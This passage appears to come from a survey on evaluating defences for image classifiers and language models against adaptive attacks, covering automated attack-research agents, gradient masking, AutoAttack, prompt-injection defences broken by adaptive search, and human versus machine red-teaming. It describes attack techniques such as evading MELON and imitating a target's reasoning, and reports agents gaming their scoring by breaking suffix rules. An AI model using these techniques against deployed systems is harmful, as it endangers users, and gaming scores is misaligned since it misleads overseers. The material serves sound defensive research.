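In all these tests, the language model writes the attack itself. *Claudini* instead describes agents that write and improve the program that searches for attacks. The agent, in most runs Claude Opus 4.6 working through the coding tool Claude Code, starts with the code and results of 33 earlier suffix-search methods, including GCG. It reads them, writes a program for a new method and submits it for testing with a fixed amount of computing. Then it looks at the result and begins again, without human input.

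One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it label a harmful query as safe. The agent developed its methods on a single query, and the final test used 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | Loss on the development query | Loss on the 40 held-out queries | Held-out queries that got through |
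|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG, the best earlier method | 0.02 | 0.91 | 48% |
| Agent's method, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Agent's method, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

The earlier method did better on the query used for development and much worse on the rest. With 40 queries, the gap between 48% and 80% is 13 queries, which is large enough to take seriously. The two runs reached similar results with quite different algorithms.

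In another experiment, the agent developed methods for making three small models output random sequences of ten tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the methods could improve only by searching better. They then succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier method, even after an automatic tuner had adjusted that method's settings. The algorithm carried over to the new model, but each attack still needed that model's gradients. The goal was also easy to specify, since the attack only had to make the model output one fixed harmless word.

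The agents depended on earlier human work. The best loss on one model's random targets was 0.12 when the agent started with the full library and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. Even in the second case, the agent found another published method online, so 2.12 isn't what it would achieve by itself. Most of the progress came from combining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings. The new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as replacing a few tokens at random.

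The agents also exploited the scoring. In one run, after about 95 attempts, Claude began making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, trying many random seeds, and starting each search from the previous best answer. The loss on the development query fell sharply, but the methods did no better on held-out queries. In a separate run, GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that the suffix had room for the target text and put it there. The rules allowed this, but it didn't produce a better search algorithm, and the researchers told it to stop. Held-out tests catch the first kind of exploit, but someone has to read the code to catch the second, because the shortcut works just as well on new random targets.

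*Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least survive this kind of automated research before anyone believes it is robust. The demand seems reasonable for defences whose weights a tester can use, because the agents mostly recombined published methods, and a patient human researcher could probably break any defence that they broke.

### Getting the defence to run

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) left more of the work to the agent than *Claudini*, which gave its agents working code, usable gradients and a clear score. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of real defences for image classifiers, taken from researchers' own code, and 24 similar defences rewritten as exercises for students. The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the permitted perturbation. An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to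 less than half its level without an attack.

| Attacker | Real defences broken | Exercise-style defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The first two rows come from the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, in which the best scores were 21% and 75%, from different models. The last two come from the conference version, published later that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 score almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences, so scores on the exercises' tidy code are a poor guide to how well a model handles messy code.

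Carlini and colleagues split the task into four steps, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to take an image and return a prediction. It computed gradients for 22, ran a working one-step attack on 13 and ran a working multi-step attack on 11. Most failures came before any attack started. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have. In one case, the agent made up a gradient for a step that has none, and the result was useless for finding adversarial examples.

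These are largely failures of software engineering, so an agent may have failed to break a defence in 2025 only because the defence's code was outdated. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, and the scores probably understate what current agents can do. The attacks already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

### Recording why an attack works

A list of successful attacks becomes outdated when the target changes. If an old attack fails on a new version, the weakness may be gone, or the attack's wording may no longer work. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent records an explanation with each attack, including the condition that makes the attack possible and the observation that would prove the explanation wrong. In one example, several routine edits to a software project, each harmless alone, together remove a security check. The explanation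 is that the target judges each step separately, and a tester can try the same idea on other tasks.

The agent has to commit to its explanation before it writes the attack, so it can't invent one afterwards. An explanation enters the permanent collection only after at least three confirmations, one of which must be a successful attack. It must also satisfy

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6

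Three confirmations in four tests are enough to pass (0.67), but three in five are not (0.57). Every ten rounds, a separate critic looks for attacks that exploit the scoring and for kinds of attack the agent has neglected, the two failures described earlier. Removing the critic barely changed success during the search, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new tasks by 17.8 percentage points. Search results alone would therefore have hidden most of the critic's benefit.

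Mao and colleagues attacked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each running three models from other developers. On new tasks, with one attempt each and no feedback, attacks using the collected explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. Part of this lead may come from the ability of the attacking models, because they ran their own search with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but the rivals' searches with Qwen-3.7-Max.

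The attacks published with the three benchmarks, used unchanged, succeeded about 37% of the time on average. They succeeded more often than any of the rival search methods, and on one benchmark they slightly outperformed the new method too. They had an advantage because their designers wrote them for those particular tasks, but a tester should still try the published attacks before running a search.

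## Measuring robustness against an attacker that adapts

When an attack fails, the success rate alone doesn't show whether the target was robust or the attack was weak. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester studies the finished defence, designs attacks against it and improves them until more effort stops helping.

### The procedure

1. Attack the target without the defence. If an attack fails even there, its failure against the defended version is no evidence for the defence.
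2. Run the standard attacks on the defended target. They are cheap, and a defence that falls to them needs no further study.
3. Design attacks against the defence itself. This means reading its description and code, working out what a successful input would have to do, and changing the attack's objective to match.
4. Raise the budget of steps, queries and restarts until the success rate levels off. Then start again from somewhere else, because a flat curve can also mean that one search got stuck.
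5. Read the successful attacks one by one to check that each reached the stated goal within the rules.
6. Measure ordinary performance with the defence switched on, including over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system turns down. A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

Passing all six steps does not prove that a defence is robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does. They compare the final adaptive attack to a model's final test on unseen data. Developers who change the defence after seeing the result need to test it again with a new attack.

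### Gradient masking

Many early defences for image classifiers relied on gradient masking, which makes adversarial examples hard to find by following the gradient but doesn't remove them. For example, a classifier might first round each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. An adversarial image may still exist well within the budget.

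Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, without offering a proof. Seven relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, while keeping to each paper's own threat model. They found three causes and a remedy for each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs that step as usual on the way forward, but on the way back replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step g returns roughly what it received, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can simply treat its derivative as 1.
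- Some defences are random. If the classifier resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient differs from run to run, so the attacker averages it over many runs. The designers of one such defence had called a broader attack computationally impossible. Averaging cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.
- Some defences run such a long calculation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the search in terms of other variables that avoid the long calculation.

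One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under their white-box attack. But accuracy was 67% on adversarial images made for a different network. A white-box attacker can use those images too, so the true white-box accuracy could be no higher than 67%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding in their attack. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker, probably because the encoded network had trained against a poor attack.

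Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could swap in a picture of something else, so any rate below 100% is the attack's fault.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
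- A larger perturbation budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Any of these signs is good evidence that the test was too weak, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and argue that the five signs don't cover every case of masking.

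### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they tested from leading conferences, using only well-known techniques. The designers had often tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it to the new defence.

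One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that added random noise to an image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues examined why it caught the standard attacks. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the classifier ends up abnormally confident in the wrong label. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can restore the original label. A successful attack therefore had to produce an image that the classifier mislabeled with ordinary confidence and that was about as resistant to noise as an ordinary image.

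They took an unaltered image x_t from another class and searched for a small change that would give the attacked image x′ the same scores, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

where z is the list of raw scores. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they also averaged over the noise during the search, it caught none, fewer than its rate of false alarms on ordinary images.

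Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss forms a series of small plateaus with jumps between them. The gradient describes only the plateau where the search is. The designers claimed 50.0% accuracy when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or two million gradient evaluations per image.

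These attacks had little in common, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The agents in *Claudini* and *AutoAdvExBench* have since automated part of the work, but someone still has to define the goal and check for shortcuts.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The standard attacks in step 2 are easier to automate. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four of them into a package called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the tester to get wrong.

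Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. Each begins with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. One version uses the ordinary training loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when the network is very confident. A designer could make any network look robust by multiplying all its scores by 1,000, which changes none of its decisions. The other version therefore uses a loss that such scaling can't affect. In its basic form, this is

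loss = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

where z_y is the score of the true label. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks works on it. This is stricter than reporting the best single attack, since different attacks often succeed on different images.

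Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from recent papers, leaving aside those with random components. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. One digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples lost only three percentage points.

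AutoAttack is meant as a minimal test, and its results on the k-Winners-Take-All defense show why it can't be more than that. Of its four attacks, FAB found no adversarial examples, the two versions of PGD left accuracies of 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack left 20.4%. Together they reduced accuracy to 18.5%, whereas the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. The two teams may have tested slightly different networks, since they quote different accuracies as the defense's original claim (52.4% and 50.0%). Still, the AutoAttack results already contained a warning, because Square Attack, the only one of the four that doesn't use gradients, did best.

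*RobustBench* (2020) ranks image classifiers on a public leaderboard by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its entry rules are meant to keep out defences that only obstruct gradient attacks. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy found in any evaluation, including those using attacks designed for a particular entry, and this is the figure to quote.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the leaderboard's usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. But AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detectors, and the noise-based detector above failed once an attack accounted for it. The objection does show that a leaderboard result is narrow, since it covers only the classifier under one threat model, and a product may well have other checks in front of the classifier.

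### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models then repeated the mistake. According to Nasr and colleagues, most tests of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection used fixed lists of old attacks or generic algorithms with small budgets. In October 2025 they published attacks on twelve defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences change the text around the input. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds protective wording optimised against known attacks.
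- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate models that screen for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input. MELON runs the agent again with a dummy task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls.

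Nasr and colleagues drew on four families of attack and chose the ones most likely to work against each defence. All four propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the search. The gradient attack was GCG, which they used only on RPO. In the reinforcement learning attack, they gave an attacking model the methods section of the defence's paper and let it make five attempts per session, with a score after each. They ran 32 sessions per test case and used GRPO to update the model's weights across them. In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and a second model scored the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. In the fourth family, human attackers competed for prizes.

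The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every tested case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model then did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy. The table shows how the evolutionary search performed with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark.

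| Defence | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The attack success rate against the model MetaSecAlign rose from 5% with the static attack to 96% with the adaptive one. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

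Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for the two prompting defences in the table as a static rate as low as 1% and an adaptive rate above 95%, but the detailed results vary by model. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, which was already trained against injection. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the static rate was 0% for both defences, and the adaptive rate was 47% for Spotlighting and 69% for Prompt Sandwiching.

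The static attack also scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so those zeros aren't evidence that either defence works. The adaptive search broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add nothing, which fits the other three models they tested. But Spotlighting seems to have protected GPT-5 Mini in about 22 of the 80 scenarios, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The gap may still reflect a limited search, since they ran the search only once per scenario and expect that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini too.

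The last column matters as much as the others. Protect AI and PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. PIGuard was the hardest filter to beat, but few operators would accept that loss. Nobody has shown that it would stay hard to beat at a more tolerant setting. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, also reports performance on the intended task alongside the attack success rate.

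MELON's protection depended partly on attackers not knowing how it worked. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an attacker who knew nothing about the defence succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker who knew how it worked added a condition that switched the attack off during the defence's dummy task, and succeeded 95% of the time.

Reading the attempts by hand also revealed attacks that scored well but showed little about the defence. Against StruQ, where the goal was to make the model print a set phrase, the attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised its score because language models tend to echo what they read.

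These twelve defences don't represent every approach. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. *AutoDojo*, which tests ten defences with a cheaper adaptive attack, found that some defences built into the surrounding system did protect the agent.

A low success rate for adaptive attacks also needs checking. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary report without peer review, tested a defence that controls an agent's actions from outside the model. The attack success rate fell from 4.2% with static attacks to 2.6% with adaptive ones. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on the static attacks, so its true success rate can't be lower than theirs. Either the search for adaptive attacks was weak or the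 difference is noise, which is quite possible with a sample size of three.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The earlier formula for repeated independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, assumes that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. If they aren't, the result can be very different.

| How vulnerable the scenarios are | Broken after 1 attempt | After 50 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
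| Each attempt works 0.05% of the time, in every scenario | 0.05% | 2.5% | 39% |
| Each attempt works 4% of the time, in every scenario | 4% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Attacks always work in 4% of scenarios and never in the rest | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A reported attack success rate of 4% could mean that an attacker who keeps trying will break nearly every scenario, or that 96% of scenarios are safe from this attack however many times it is repeated. A tester can tell which is true by attacking each scenario many times and reporting the results for each one.

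A very low success rate per attempt doesn't rule out an eventual success. Contestants in the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues beat every scenario, including some where the share of successful submissions rounded to 0.0%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observed the effect of uneven vulnerability in two small Llama 2 models. They varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. With one attempt per request, the success rate for harmful requests was about 20% under nearly all the settings. With 49 attempts, the success rate rose as the settings became more random. Many requests had practically no chance of succeeding under the less random settings. More randomness gave some of them a small chance, which was often enough for at least one of the 49 attempts to succeed.

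The same arithmetic can make a poor attack look good. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG. The new method could choose from 392 replies to each request, while GCG had only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to one of the Llama 2 models 50 times each without a jailbreak, and 83% worked at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another team's study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A new attack should have to beat simply repeating the request, without a jailbreak, for the same number of attempts.

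### When nothing gets through

A test with no successes doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound. After 300 failed attacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

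*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language-model attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds as it tried to extract secrets from a chatbot. Of nine configurations, the only one that leaked nothing was a filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it. It was attacked 15,000 times, so the upper bound on its leak rate is 0.02% per attack. At that rate, an attacker making 5,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding. The attacks were not independent, because they built on one another, so the real uncertainty is larger than this bound implies.

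The static template failed against the undefended GPT-5 Mini in all 80 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 4% on its success rate. This limit applies only to more attacks of the same kind. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

### Judge errors and unfair comparisons

A judge that makes mistakes can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Suppose that attacks really succeed at a rate α. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will on average be

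measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, which both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it measures 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, because it makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes recognised (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures wrongly counted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
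| Measured success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two error rates follow from the figures in the example. Anyone who knows them can recover the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For B this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 0.5. Estimating the error rates requires people to grade a sample of replies from each system, which few studies do. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real example of the problem, a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

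The requests may also be badly chosen, in which case a high success rate is weak evidence about safety. In one published test, ten requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering them would clearly break the rules in only one case.

Even with a perfect judge, two defense results are comparable only if they were measured under the same threat model. PIGuard let through 28.0% of attacks in *AutoDojo*, where the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the attacker had a small query budget. It let through 71% in the test by Nasr and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and up to 800 queries. The agent, the attack and the budget all differed, so the higher rate doesn't mean PIGuard got worse, and we can't tell from these two numbers how much each difference mattered.

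When attackers make enough attempts, even knowing that a model was broken stops being informative. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest with more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was broken at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

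### A checklist for published claims

- The claim is precise enough for a stranger to refute. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy under changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, with full white-box access.
- The paper gives results for the same attacks with the defence switched off.
- Someone who knew how the defence worked designed an attack after the defence was final, and the paper explains what the attack changed and why.
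- A graph or table shows the success rate against the budget, and it has levelled off over several independent runs.
- The results for an image classifier show none of the five signs of gradient masking.
- The success rate has a stated unit, such as attempts or scenarios, and a stated number of attempts per scenario.
- A rate of zero comes with the number of trials, so that readers can work out 3/n.
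- People have checked a sample of the judge's decisions for each system in the comparison, and have read the successful attacks.
- Ordinary performance and over-refusal appear beside the success rate, measured with the same settings.
- The code and, where possible, the model are available for other people to attack.

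## Choosing between human and machine attackers

Testers can use people, programs or both as attackers in an adaptive test. Whether people or programs find more weaknesses depends on the kind of target, and for language models the answer seems to have changed between 2025 and 2026.

### Images, games and text

Simple programs have been better than people at attacking image models from the start. A person can't work out by eye which way to shift thousands of pixel values, but a program can get this from one gradient. Nasr and colleagues recall that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, broke image defences far more effectively than any human could. People still had to study each defence and write the code that attacked it. The programs' advantage also depends on what the attacker is allowed to change. If any change to a stop sign is allowed, a person can just cover it with a bag.

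In Go, a program found the ring trick, and a person then learned it from the program's games.

For years, people were better than machines at attacking models through text, because gradients are only a rough guide to which words to swap, while people already know how to flatter, bluff and invent a pretext. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that defences tested mainly against single messages did not protect models from expert human attackers who chatted with them over many turns.

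### People against a search program in 2025

Nasr and colleagues compared people directly with their evolutionary search. More than 500 people entered their competition, which used scenarios from AgentDojo and some of the twelve defences described earlier. Participants wrote injections, watched the agent respond in real time and could try again. The organisers hid the models' names and didn't say whether a defence was in place. They paid $200 for the shortest successful injection in each challenge and up to $8,000 to the highest scorers.

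People and the search attacked 29 of the same scenarios.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Evolutionary search, one run of up to 800 queries | 69% |
| The two other participants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

A crowd of human attackers achieved the perfect score, and a crowd gains from many attempts just as a single attacker does. The search had only one run per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several runs would have improved its results considerably. The best individual beat the search by about two scenarios. On this evidence, the search was roughly as good as a strong individual in 2025, and a large crowd was better than either.

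The share of human submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. In the PromptGuard challenge, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with the filter on and 9.3% with it off. A filter that only blocks messages can't help an attacker, so the difference probably comes from who was attacking and what they had already learned. A program is better suited to this comparison because it can repeat the same search with and without the defence.

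### What 464 people found

Another contest followed in late 2025, the one that CAISI helped to analyse. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had one place where the attacker could insert text, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The attacker could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out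 of the summary.

Most scenarios also required concealment. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked that the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

Excluding duplicates, participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. Participants may have kept finding new attacks, but reusing a working template would produce the same pattern.

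These rates don't carry over to products. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their extra filters, most of the models ran without their reasoning mode, and the attackers knew more about the conversation than a stranger would. On the other hand, each attack had to work in a single turn, so attackers couldn't build up to a request over several turns.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. A tester who wants attacks that transfer should therefore develop them on the most robust model available. It isn't clear why attacks that break robust models transfer better. They may exploit a weakness that all the models share, as Dziemian and colleagues suggest,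 or they may come from the most skilled participants. About 50 people accounted for 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 versions of a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and the template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### GPT-Red's 84% against 13%

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker GPT-Red had succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a replica of this contest, compared with 13% for people. The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

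Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without GPT-Red's extra training.

| Attacker | Feedback while writing the attack | Success against GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | Live replies from the model they were attacking | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one attack | None | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5, repeated queries | Results of test attacks on GPT-5.1 | Much higher |
| GPT-Red, repeated queries | Results of test attacks on GPT-5.1 | 84% |

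Access to the target and repeated tries explain part of GPT-Red's lead. Training explains another part, since GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries.

But the people in the contest had access to the agent too, since they saw its reply to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made about four attempts per submission. GPT-Red's query tool can return more than a reply, including a judge's feedback and the probability the target gave each word. Even so, it is odd that people who saw live replies did no better than a model working without them.

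The explanation may lie in how OpenAI calculated the human figure. Wallace and colleagues announced it as a share of scenarios, but their paper compares average success rates. The figure is too low to be the share of the original scenarios that people broke between them. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, and their collection contains 109 for GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply only 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%), even though it joined the contest partway through and received the fewest attempts of any model.

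According to the paper, the test set consisted of scenarios with attacks written by people, and the team replaced those attacks with new ones. The 13% may therefore be the average success rate of the human attacks when replayed on GPT-5.1. People had developed most of the contest's collected attacks on other models, so if this reading is right, the test compared old attacks, mostly aimed at those models, with new ones aimed at GPT-5.1.

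GPT-Red's 84% is still far above what most attackers achieve on their own, but the ratio of 84 to 13 doesn't measure how much better GPT-Red is than a person. A fair test would give experienced people the same target, feedback and number of queries, and report results for individuals and teams separately.

Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. Their test couldn't measure how well either finds new ones, because the scenario, the goal and the place for the injection were fixed in advance.

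### How the attacks differ

Attacks by language-model agents can be hard to tell from human ones, unlike the gibberish that gradient searches usually produce. For example, GPT-Red learned to write text that imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target follows the attacker's instruction as if it had already decided to. Wallace and colleagues say this technique was new when GPT-Red found it. People in the contest used the same basic idea in nearly 14,000 attempts. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified, 4.3%, though several others came close.

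Machine attackers can be more persistent than human ones. In one test, GPT-Red extracted a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing the possible values into groups and querying the target to narrow them down. GPT-Red also adapts closely to its target. When an early version attacked nine models, the attacks it found for one often failed on others.

Automated attackers have been poor at finding new attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that they often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. They also exploit scoring errors, as the attacker that repeated a set phrase did against StruQ. Human attackers fail in more varied ways. Nasr and colleagues warn that many contest entries come from people who are inexperienced or who submit the same thing repeatedly, possibly with a script.

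Human attackers share techniques informally, and contest participants could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the next. AI agents can reuse techniques within a single run. In a test with ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each chose which scenario to attack next and applied lessons from earlier ones. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones.

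Human attempts can be cheap. The $40,000 in prizes is about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per success. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 for 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 of them successful, which is about 10 cents per attempt and $2.80 per success. These figures leave out staff and computing costs and depend on many people working for a small chance of a prize. Each new model also needs a new contest, which takes weeks. GPT-Red took about as much computing to train as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, but OpenAI can now run it on each new model without recruiting anyone.

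Repeating attacks helps only up to a point. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections in a benchmark had a success rate of 4.7% against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Some cases evidently resist repeated attempts, and a new idea may help more there than another thousand tries.

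### What criminals use

All these attackers had permission. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argued that criminals get past learned systems with simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on powerful algorithms. In one case study, they examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector and found that the criminals had made simple changes to how the pages looked, with no sign of a gradient search. This makes economic sense, because someone who can put up hundreds of pages at almost no cost doesn't need each one to work.

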